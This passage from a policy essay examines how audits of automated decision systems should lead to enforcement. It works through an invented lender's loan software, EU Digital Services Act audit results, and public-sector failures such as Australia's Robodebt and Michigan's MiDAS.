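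The lender learns only later whether an approved loan is repaid. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait a "blind period" and simulates waits of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 payment transactions. Monitoring caught every simulated change in the kinds of transaction arriving, but it missed changes in which transactions were fraudulent when the transactions themselves looked the same. Likewise, a downturn could make freelancers less able to repay while the lender saw the same mix of them every month.

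When an annual audit samples three-year loans that are still running, it can test whether the decisions followed the declared rules and mark any claim about repayment as undetermined. The custodian should keep the sampled files until the loans end, so that the panel can then judge those claims and the designation body can rescore the auditor.

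## What must follow from a finding

Suppose the panel finds ten wrong refusals among the invented lender's 181 sampled files, when the regime allows only four. The lender has failed its audit, but the translator still has no loan and the software still reads only one bank account. Diakopoulos points out that an audit can't guarantee accountability, because it only produces information that somebody else has to use. A regime must therefore specify who has to use that information and oblige them to act.

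Facebook's civil rights audit had no rule requiring the company to act on the findings. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018, and in July 2020 the auditors published an 89-page report that harshly criticized the company, particularly for leaving up certain posts by President Trump. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them. The head of one civil rights group called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* credits the auditors with real independence but notes that nothing could force the company to change.

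### From a failed audit to a new decision

| Step | Who should decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the findings | The lender | A fixed deadline, and reasons for each finding it rejects |
| Disputed findings | A panel of other auditors | Members took no part in the original audit |
| Temporary restriction | The regulator, or an automatic rule | Covers only the affected decisions |
| Correction and retest | The lender corrects, an auditor tests | The test uses new files |
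| Fine or long suspension | The regulator | Published reasons |
| Notice and reopening | The regulator orders it, the lender pays | The custodian's copies supply the list of people |
| Appeal | A court for the lender, a new adjudicator for applicants | Restrictions stay in force meanwhile |

Kalkar and colleagues propose the panel for disputed findings and would pay it from the common fund's reserve. While the lender disputes the finding, its software wrongly refuses about three more people a day, so the regulator needs the power to restrict the software before the dispute ends. If seven of the ten errors involve irregular earnings, loan officers could take over those applications and leave the rest to the software.

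Part of this is automatic under deVadoss's conformance claim, which already commits the lender to its fallback after an alarm or on expiry. A lender that carried on would be breaking a commitment it had filed, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether carrying on was reasonable. American airworthiness certificates work similarly, remaining valid only while the aircraft gets the required maintenance. An automatic rule is useful when a regulator is short of staff or reluctant to confront a large company.

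Kalkar and colleagues would also have the auditor check that a correction hasn't broken something else. For example, software that reads both of the translator's accounts might count a transfer between them as income and approve loans that people can't afford. The retest needs new files because the lender could otherwise fix only the ten known cases.

Finding the other victims is harder. Ten errors in 181 files suggest about 1,100 wrong refusals over the year, though the true number could plausibly be between about 500 and 2,000. Rerunning the stored records through the corrected software wouldn't help the translator, whose record never included the second account. The lender would have to write to all 4,000 refused applicants with irregular earnings, explain the fault and ask whether they have other accounts. At $50 a file, judging all 4,000 again would cost $200,000, compared with $1 million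 for all 20,000 refusals. For the other 16,000, the lender could rerun the records and have a person judge only the results that change.

A new decision may also come too late. If the translator has already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, a court or ombudsman would have to decide on compensation. The lender's appeal raises the same concern. A fine can wait for the court's judgment because a court can order a refund, but the restriction should stay in place during the appeal because lifting it would expose more applicants to the fault.

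### Why someone else should set the penalty

Kalkar and colleagues treat an auditor's findings as "evidence, not verdicts". Regulators decide what a company must correct, and courts decide whether it is liable. An auditor that also set the fine would be ruling on its own work, so a case it misjudged could lead directly to a punishment. The company's engineers would probably also stop speaking freely to the auditor. The right penalty depends on matters the auditor hasn't studied, such as whether a lender's applicants could borrow elsewhere during a suspension.

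The auditor should have no power beyond its report, except to refuse a certificate and to warn the regulator immediately about serious harm.

Under this division, the regulator may do nothing, as mostly happened with New York City's hiring law. A regime could require the regulator to publish, within 60 days of every failed audit, what it has ordered or why it has ordered nothing. Refused applicants should be able to challenge that decision in court.

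### What happened after the Digital Services Act audits

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act provide the best record of what companies and regulators do with audits. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The auditor must recommend changes whenever an opinion isn't fully positive (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The platform then has a month to write an implementation report, which must justify rejecting any recommendation.

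KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions in the first two published rounds. KPMG carries out some of these audits itself.

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
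| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's earlier *From regulation to reality* counted 18 of the first 19 platforms as negative, probably because it included the two without an overall opinion. Most platforms meet most of their obligations but still fail overall, because failing one or two can be enough for a negative overall opinion. The most common failure in the second round concerned notices telling people what a platform had decided and how to challenge it, with 43% of the reports negative on that duty.

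The fall in negative opinions is less encouraging than it looks, because the percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. For example, FTI Consulting, the first auditor of the social network X, found that X had broken its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but never gave it to the auditor. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reports that X rejected the recommendations on these duties, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. X then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on the matters under investigation, so the negative opinions on systemic risk disappeared even though X had refused to make the recommended changes.

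BDO was following guidance from an industry group of large audit firms. Under the same guidance, auditors had given no opinion on the same duties for four other platforms in the first round. The stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them. In either case, the audit gives no opinion on matters a regulator already has reason to worry about. A lending regime should require auditors to report their findings even while an investigation is under way, and leave the regulator free to disagree.

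Other platforms received recommendations that were easy to accept. In the first round, auditors advised AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment, but didn't identify a particular feature that should have had one. KPMG reports that compliance improved in several areas, including recommender systems, but finds limited evidence of lasting fixes to decision notices.

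The third round isn't complete. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would threaten privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI can repeat that finding every year, but only a regulator or court can make Pornhub change.

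*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators searched the first round of reports for recurring risks. There is much less evidence that the audits led to penalties. By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. KPMG attributes the investigations to the answers the Commission received. Three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine against X. The Commission had opened its case against X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. It was also investigating AliExpress before then, and has since fined it €550 million. The audits therefore didn't start either investigation, though they may have supplied useful background.

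This matters more now that the audits are starting to cover AI products directly. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026.

### Should an audit protect anyone in court?

Where audits are voluntary, companies need a reason to have one. An audit can produce a document that an opponent could later use against the company in court, so a company may prefer not to know about its faults. Legal credit for passing could offset that risk.

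Connecticut will try a cautious version of this from October 2027. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a company can show a court that an approved organisation verified its AI model, but only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only for a harm the verification covered. The company can't use the verification against the state's Attorney General or agencies. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to carry out a required correction. The last condition is the best part of the law because it gives companies a reason to act on the findings.

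The hypothetical lender would gain little, since a refused loan is usually neither an injury nor property damage. The standards could also be weak, because under the Act each organisation proposes its own definition of acceptable risk when it applies for approval, although Kalkar and colleagues describe the standards as set by the state.

The case against such rewards is that a poor audit earns the same credit as a good one. The German Marshall Fund cites the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission required from companies after violations. One assessment suggested that Google was complying perfectly, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period assessed.

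How much a pass should count depends on how often the auditor passes bad systems. In an honest 181-file audit, a lender with 2% wrong refusals is more than 700 times as likely to pass as one with 8%. If a lenient auditor passes 95% of good lenders and 90% of bad ones, a pass is very weak evidence that a lender is good. A court should therefore see the auditor's record on re-checked files alongside the certificate.

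Connecticut must evaluate its pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. Few injury suits will have reached judgment by then, so the state will probably learn more about how many companies signed up than about whether the verifications deserved any weight.

The 2026 federal discussion draft would instead protect the verifiers from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that lawmakers drew a stand-alone bill on audits from that draft in July. If Albert is right about the auditors' fear of liability, some protection could produce franker reports. But the draft would also protect careless auditors. A narrower rule would protect careful, documented judgements that later prove wrong and leave auditors liable for negligence, perhaps up to a fixed amount they could insure against.

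Connecticut's seems the easier of these rewards to defend, because a judge can give a weak audit little weight. Such rewards are unnecessary when audits are compulsory.

### Retaking the audit until the lender passes

A lender that fails should be able to fix its software and try again. But if every attempt has a 5% chance of passing a lender exactly at the error limit, the chance of at least one pass in *J* independent attempts is

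1 − 0.95<sup>J</sup>

The chance of passing at least once is 23% in five attempts, 40% in ten and 71% in 24. Repeated attempts help worse lenders less. If each attempt uses 181 files, a lender with 6% wrong refusals has a 29% chance of passing at least once in 24 attempts, and a lender with 8% has about a 2% chance.

The simplest remedy is to divide one 5% allowance across a fixed number of attempts. With five attempts, each may have at most a 1% chance of passing a lender at the limit.

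| Rule for each of five attempts | Lender at 5% passes at least once | Lender at 2% passes first time |
|---|---|---|
| 181 files, at most 4 errors | 22% | 70% |
| 181 files, at most 2 errors | 2.6% | 30% |
| 400 files, at most 10 errors | 4.6% | 82% |

Tightening the pass mark without adding files would mostly punish good lenders. A larger sample solves this but raises the cost per attempt from $9,050 to $20,000.

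With unlimited attempts, the halving rule that deVadoss simulated still keeps the total risk within 5%, but hardly any acceptable systems passed after the fifteenth attempt. An alternative called alpha-investing lets a company earn back some allowance whenever it passes. It kept 92% of acceptable systems in use, but at least one bad system passed in 34% of the simulated sequences, compared with 23% when the same test was repeated. Its advantage is that it guarantees bad systems will make up at most roughly 5% of those that pass, even if most of the systems tested are bad. That may suit a regulator supervising hundreds of systems, but it doesn't protect applicants at a lender whose bad system passes.

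For a single lender, a fixed number of attempts with larger samples seems better. The limit should apply to the company, as deVadoss suggests, because otherwise the lender could rename its system and start again. The rules also have to specify when the limit resets, so that a trivial software update doesn't give the lender five more attempts.

### Counting the cost of the human fallback

A regulator also needs a sensible way to judge whether a restriction worked. Suppose the lender's software usually makes 1,120 wrong refusals a year on 20,000 applications, including 800 among the 4,000 applicants with irregular earnings. Loan officers reviewing the same applications would wrongly refuse 3% of applicants with irregular earnings and 3% of the rest, at a cost of $40 a review.

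| Arrangement | Wrong refusals by the software | All wrong refusals | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 1,120 | 1,120 | $0 |
| Officers decide irregular earnings only | 320 | 440 | $160,000 |
| Officers decide everything | 0 | 600 | $800,000 |

Withdrawing the software completely would produce 160 more wrong refusals than the narrow restriction, because the officers are worse than the software at judging ordinary applications. It would also cost five times as much. A regulator that counted only the software's failures would still choose complete withdrawal.

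Counting human errors too is an improvement, but it still leaves out the cost of the reviews. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the software's error rate, *p*<sub>f</sub> the officers' error rate, *h* the harm from one wrong refusal and *f* the cost of one review. Withdrawing the software is worthwhile only if

*f* < (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>f</sub>) × *h*

If a wrong refusal does $1,000 of harm, withdrawing the software for all applications saves (5.6% − 3%) × $1,000 = $26 per application, less than the $40 a review costs. Withdrawing it only for applications with irregular earnings saves (20% − 3%) × $1,000 = $170 per application, well above the cost of the review.

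deVadoss simulated a system whose error rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 cases. Switching to the fallback after an alarm cut the average number of failures from 219.9 to 40.6. But when each fallback case cost a fifth as much as a failure, the total loss rose from 219.9 to 229.4. An incident report showing only failures would have presented this as a great success.

deVadoss would therefore require operators to disclose the cost of the fallback and how often they use it. The lender pays for the reviews while applicants bear most of the harm from wrong refusals, so it has a reason to exaggerate the cost, and an auditor should check the figure against staff time and pay. High costs also shouldn't excuse a lender from its error limit. In this example, leaving the software in charge breaks the 5% limit, while both restrictions meet it, so the regulator should choose the narrow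 one.

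## When a public authority runs the system

Suppose the government bought the invented lender and ran it as a public loan scheme. It could then write the lending rules, run the software, keep the records and set the auditor's budget. Unlike a private lender, it could also change the law retrospectively so that last year's wrong refusals became correct. The translator would be worse off too. Someone whose unemployment benefit stops can't apply to a different government the way someone refused a loan can try another lender.

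The obvious remedy is to give the checking to a part of the state that the ministry running the system doesn't control.

### Which public body could do the checking?

| Body | Legal basis | Budget | Access | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor general | Constitution or statute | Usually voted by the legislature | Broad access to agencies' records, less to their suppliers' | None |
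| Ombudsman | Statute | Usually part of the government's budget | Can demand documents, after a complaint or on its own initiative | None |
| Court | Constitution | The court system's | Whatever the parties must disclose | Yes, once somebody sues |
| Data protection authority | Data protection law | Usually part of the government's budget | Wide, but only on the use of personal data | Yes in the EU, subject to appeal |
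| Legislature | Constitution | Largely its own | Can question ministers and call for papers | Yes, by changing the law or withholding money |

Auditors general have the best routine access, provided the law grants it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) compares this with company audits, where the law requires an audit and specifies who must receive the results. But an auditor general can only report that a system is failing, and the minister can ignore the report. Ministers can also ignore an ombudsman's findings, though complaining to an ombudsman is free.

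Courts can stop a system outright. A court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a Dutch system for spotting possible welfare fraud, was unlawful under the European right to private life, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts. But a court can act only after someone brings a claim, and the claimant then has to get the evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists 30 disputes over government benefits. Challengers in Idaho and Arkansas got full access to the evidence and won, while a challenge in Indiana failed with no access. Access doesn't explain every outcome, since Californians reversed a mass lockout from unemployment benefits without any.

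Data protection authorities can act without a lawsuit. In 2020, Austria's authority banned an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, partly by gender and caring duties, but an administrative court overturned the ban within months. Fines work badly against a ministry because the money only moves from one public account to another.

A legislature has the most power but is often the least inclined to use it, because the governing party usually controls the votes. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an exception. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that the authority falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud and that the government resigned in 2021. By then, families had spent years repaying money they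 didn't owe.

### Robodebt calculated debts that didn't exist

Australia's Robodebt scheme tested nearly all of these bodies. It began as a trial in 2015 and became largely automated in 2016. It compared tax records with the income that benefit recipients had reported, to find people who had been overpaid.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported, they had to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they couldn't, or never saw the letter about it, the software used the average to calculate a debt.

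Take an invented worker who has no job for the first 13 fortnights of the year and earns A$26,000 over the other 13. The worker claims benefits only while unemployed. Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The true entitlement is A$550 for each fortnight without work, and the worker receives exactly that. The averaged calculation goes like this:

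Average income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Supposed entitlement = A$550 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$100

Supposed debt = (A$550 − A$100) × 13 = A$5,850

The worker owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but benefit claimants often have irregular work, so the method was least accurate for the people it was used on. An auditor who reran the calculation from the stored records would get the same A$5,850 and find nothing wrong.

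The fault was that no law allowed the government to create a debt this way. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 stated that no change in the law was necessary. A verification regime for a public system therefore needs a step that one for a private lender doesn't. Somebody outside the ministry has to compare the declared rules with the statute before anyone audits decisions against those rules.

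### What officials told the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began examining the scheme in January 2017. The social services department then obtained new advice from its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, and assured the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful. Officials also suggested wording for the report, and the Ombudsman's office adopted some of it.

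The report, published that April, criticised the letters and the difficulty of getting help, but it didn't address whether averaging was lawful. It also found the debts accurate on the information the agency held, as the A$5,850 in the example was. The investigation made things worse, because ministers and officials then cited its independent report in the scheme's defence.

Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled from March 2017 that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way of finding out about the rulings. After losing a case, the agency could cancel that person's debt and keep sending letters to everyone else.

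The scheme ended only when claimants went to the Federal Court. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, brought a case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no valid basis. A class action followed. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

Even then, the public didn't know who had been aware of the legal problem. A Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, found out. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It traced the 2014 advice through the departments and found that officials had set out to mislead the Ombudsman. This evidence helped the claimants reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million.

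Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt as a documented case of automation causing harm at scale without adequate legal control. It also shows the risk of relying on special inquiries, because a government has to choose to set up a Royal Commission. The government that set up the Robodebt commission in 2022 was examining its opponents' scheme.

### What Australia has changed

The government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The clearest change so far is the new Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for government policy, so a ruling like Carney's should be harder to keep from the public. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, which monitors the whole system of administrative review.

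From December 10, 2026, a second reform will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what personal information those programs use. This is useful to journalists looking for schemes like Robodebt. It would have done little for the worker in the example, because a privacy policy could accurately describe a program that calculates debts from tax records without mentioning that the calculation is unlawful.

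The government has been slow to act on the more ambitious recommendations. The Commission wanted a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor and audit their technical operation and fairness. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024, 16 months after the report. The government also drafted legislation requiring officials to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. That duty would be valuable, but the Ombudsman would still need staff who know which documents to ask for.

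Parliament can make unlawful decisions lawful retrospectively, which makes public systems difficult to audit. In 2023 the Ombudsman found that the government had for years used another unlawful method, called income apportionment, to spread people's earnings across benefit periods. In 2025 Parliament made the method lawful retrospectively and set up a scheme of small payments for the people affected. The practical argument for this was that recalculating decades of old debts would have been enormously expensive. But an auditor working from the amended law would now mark those decisions as correct, so any audit of a public system should also report how many decisions broke the law in force when they were made.

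### Michigan automated the accusation

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Australia's software calculated debts, but MiDAS also determined that people had committed fraud. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), it compared claimants' records with employers' filings and federal databases, and sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the online account of anyone whose figures didn't match. If a person gave the wrong answer, or didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS automatically found them guilty of fraud. It then set the penalty and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without first holding a hearing. Until August 2015, no human took part in these decisions.

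Bridge Michigan's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well* reports that an honest claimant who had made a mistake could be accused of fraud for choosing the answer "I needed the money" on the questionnaire. The penalty was up to four times the benefits received, so someone who had received $3,000 might owe that amount plus a $12,000 penalty.

A review of about 22,000 of the MiDAS fraud findings concluded that 93% didn't involve fraud. *Barriers to Evidence* and several other accounts credit this review to Michigan's Auditor General, but newspapers at the time reported that the agency had reviewed its own cases. The best-known number about MiDAS therefore came from its operator, and only after people had sued.

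The agency's fuller review, in 2017, found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. That is about 34,000, which matches the number of wrongly accused people in Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. Staff involvement lowered the error rate, but it was still unacceptably high for accusations of fraud. These percentages cover only people whom the agency accused, so they don't measure how much fraud MiDAS missed.

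The consequences lasted much longer than the automation. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that more than a thousand people declared bankruptcy, and others lost homes and job offers because of damaged credit scores. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a class action ended in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped the fully automated findings. The settlement provided $20 million for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each.

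Gilman argues that individual hearings can't correct errors on this scale. A hearing might clear one claimant, but the judge would see only that claimant's questionnaire and mismatch, and have no reason to suspect 34,000 more. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six American systems and describes Michigan's as the only one that shows the full cost of a forced reversal. New York's fraud detection for unemployment insurance, by contrast, began as a response to a crisis and became permanent without outside intervention.

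### The auditor could reach the agency but not the vendor

Michigan's constitution requires the Auditor General to audit every state department and agency, and permits investigations that help with those audits. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General prints this text at the front of its *State of Michigan Single Audit Report* (2026). Few auditors have a stronger legal basis, but the list of bodies to audit doesn't include private software companies.

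A 2026 study by Nel Escher, Nikola Banovic and Ben Green examined how the unemployment agency's dependence on its vendor impeded the Auditor General, who didn't receive complete data. A right to see an agency's records is much less useful if the agency needs its vendor's help to find or understand them.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that predicts which students need help, describes the same division of knowledge. The vendor knows what data the model uses and what its developers trained it to predict, while the institution knows the people affected and its duties to them. The contract between them keeps this knowledge separate. Audit rights often fail in practice because the system is too complex or access is too restricted. Some agencies never review a tool, because they get it as a cheap purchase, a donation or a new feature in software they already have.

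Vendors can also interfere directly with appeals. *Barriers to Evidence* reports that Idaho's health department stopped disabled people from using an assessment form in hearings about their own care because the form's publisher objected. A federal court later ordered full disclosure. In Michigan, a federal judge allowed claimants to sue the companies that had helped build and run MiDAS, according to the Detroit Free Press (2021). The threat of a lawsuit might make vendors more careful, but it also gives them a reason to reveal less.

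Michigan still has trouble supervising its suppliers. According to *Michigan lawmakers debate competing fixes after audit finds major gaps* (Murphy, 2026), the Auditor General reviewed 276 state technology contracts worth about $6.6 billion and found the monitoring insufficient. Nearly a quarter of the contracts in its sample had no monitoring reports. In another case, the state's health department disputed a finding about the vendor that handles child-support payments and indicated that it wouldn't follow the recommendation. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General (2026) replied that the department had broken the state's financial rules, but it had no power to make the department comply.

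The health department now also uses AI on applications for food aid. The ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group, had to file a public records request because the software's role in deciding who gets benefits "remains murky". Once the amount states pay for food aid depends on their error rates, Michigan will have a financial reason to make those decisions correctly, or at least to make them appear correct.

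The simplest remedy is to require access in the purchase contract. A legislature could forbid agencies to buy any system for consequential decisions unless the vendor agrees to give the auditor general the same access as the agency, a working copy of the system, and someone to explain it. The terms have to be set before the purchase, because an agency that can't operate without its vendor has little bargaining power. The requirement would also cover systems that nobody has complained about yet. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023) reports that American state and local governments often hand decisions to private vendors without public input or oversight.

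### The Dutch auditors who test algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's auditor general, examines the government's spending and performance. The constitution protects its independence by having its members appointed for life. The Court has technical staff, and in 2021 it published a framework for auditing algorithms that covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls such as passwords and backups, and ethics.

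The Court then applied the framework to nine algorithms that government bodies were using, and published the results in May 2022. The algorithms, chosen for their effect on citizens and businesses, ranged from simple decision rules to more complex models. Three met all the basic requirements. The failures in the other six included weak control over how the algorithm performed, possible bias, and the risk of data leaks or unauthorised access. The police didn't check for bias in a system that predicted where crime would happen. Two other bodies had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what, a problem similar to Michigan's.

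The nine systems were hand-picked, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. The test also checks whether an organisation has its system under control, not whether the system's decisions are right. An algorithm could pass on all five themes and still wrongly refuse the translator. The test would be better if it also checked a sample of real decisions, as the lender's audit did with 181 files.

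The Court also wrote its own criteria, so critics could object that an auditor shouldn't choose which risks matter. It largely avoids this objection by taking its requirements from existing law and professional standards and publishing them before it audits anyone, so an agency can run the test on itself first.

The Court later surveyed government organisations to find systems the public didn't know about. In October 2024 it reported that 70 organisations had disclosed 433 AI systems, many of them still experimental. The organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and only 5% of the 433 appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. The organisations supplied this information themselves, so the true number of systems may be higher. Still, the Court had a right to ask, which got it an answer that researchers in New York couldn't get by searching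 employers' websites.

The Court can't order anyone to switch off an algorithm, so ministers and parliament decide what happens next. Its strongest influence comes from auditing the ministries every year, because it can return to the same system and tell parliament whether anything has changed.

### Canada lets departments score themselves

Canada relies more on rules written at the centre of government. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets administrative policy. Before using a system to make or support decisions about people, a federal department must fill in a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The questionnaire score puts the system on one of four levels, and departments have stricter duties at higher levels.

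The department that wants to use a system answers the questions about both its risks and its precautions, and a small difference in the resulting score can change which rules apply. Suppose the department's answers give the system 58% of the possible risk points. That puts it in Level III (51% to 75%), where a person must make the final decision. But if the department also earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, such as consulting experts and checking its data, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The system then falls below 50% and into Level II, where software may decide alone.

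Peer review is meant to correct for this. From Level II upwards, the department must have qualified experts review the system and must publish the review or a plain summary of it before the system goes into use. But the department chooses the experts, who can be academics, specialists from elsewhere in government or a contractor. Publishing the review helps because other experts can see how thorough it was, but an academic who hopes for another government contract has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution auditors.

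The limited evidence on compliance is not encouraging. By spring 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had identified 303 automated tools in Canadian public agencies, while departments had published only about 20 impact assessments. The gap overstates the problem, because many of the tools don't make decisions about individuals and the directive originally left out systems acquired before April 2020. As with null compliance in New York, nobody outside government could tell how many of the missing assessments were overdue.

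In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of more than 400 AI systems. The Auditor General, who reports to parliament, could draw a random sample from it, check whether each system needed an assessment, and rescore a few of the questionnaires without seeing the department's answers. This would bring a self-assessment scheme close to independent verification without a new institution.

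### Should an agency need permission first?

Green would put the main check before a system makes its first decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), he reviews 41 policies, including Canada's directive, that rely on people to supervise algorithms. He finds that people mostly can't do this. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to judge predictions they couldn't have made themselves. Their presence then makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency blame junior staff when it fails.

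His alternative has two stages. The agency first writes a report to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be banned outright, and Green mentions the arguments for banning facial recognition and predictive policing. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
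|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together has to show that they can. Green suggests testing this in experiments, first with ordinary members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. After launch, the agency would record when staff overrule the algorithm and check those records for racial disparities.

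In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and an elected body or the public reviews it. The agency can't use the algorithm without approval. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could follow the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded. Courts can then examine whether it took the comments seriously.

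Robodebt would have had trouble in the first stage, because yearly income divided by 26 is a bad measure of what a casual worker earned in a given fortnight. But the officials who told the cabinet that no new law was necessary could have written the same in a justification report. Publication would have helped more than the report, since welfare lawyers would have seen the method in 2015 instead of working it out from their clients' letters. A regime could add an independent legal opinion, published in full.

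One objection is delay. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, warn that extra procedure raises costs, discourages agencies from acting and can keep people waiting for help they need. Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how often it would stop a bad system. Suppose an agency's staff wrongly refuse 500 people a month. Good software would reduce this to 200, so delaying it six months for review would cause 6 × 300 = 1,800 extra wrong refusals. Bad software would raise this to 800 and, like MiDAS, run for about two years before anybody stopped it, causing 24 × 300 = 7,200 extra wrong refusals.

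If *q* is the chance that the software is bad, and the review catches every bad system, the review prevents more errors than it causes when

7,200 × *q* > 1,800 × (1 − *q*)

This holds when *q* is above 20%, or above a third if the review catches only half of the bad systems. Six of the nine algorithms the Dutch auditors examined had failings, though few systems are as bad as the one in this example. Green would reserve the process for high-stakes uses, which seems right. A fixed deadline for the reviewers would limit the damage further.

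Limited expertise is harder to deal with. City councillors may not understand a validation study, and Cohen and colleagues describe how technical language shuts out people with important interests. They also describe how companies flood public consultations with favourable comments and pay for expert opinions. A vendor competing for a $50 million contract would certainly take part in a consultation, but most of the people likely to lose their benefits wouldn't unless somebody paid for their representation.

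Cohen and colleagues propose a permanent Office of Government Integrity to oversee how agencies use technical systems and data, and to detect and disclose abuses. Such an office, or an auditor general with the Dutch Court's skills, could test the agency's claims before the vote and explain them in plain language. The elected body would still decide whether the system was acceptable, but it wouldn't have to rely on the vendor's account of how well the system worked. The office would need the protections of an auditor general, because a president who could dismiss its head could use that power to control its findings.

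Elected politicians may also approve systems that harm unpopular groups, and better advice can't fix this. Gilman describes how exaggerated claims about welfare fraud have turned voters against people on benefits for decades. An elected government announced Robodebt as a budget measure to save money, and a council or parliament might well have approved it. People the majority distrusts need a court that can overrule such an approval, and a legal aid lawyer to take their case there.
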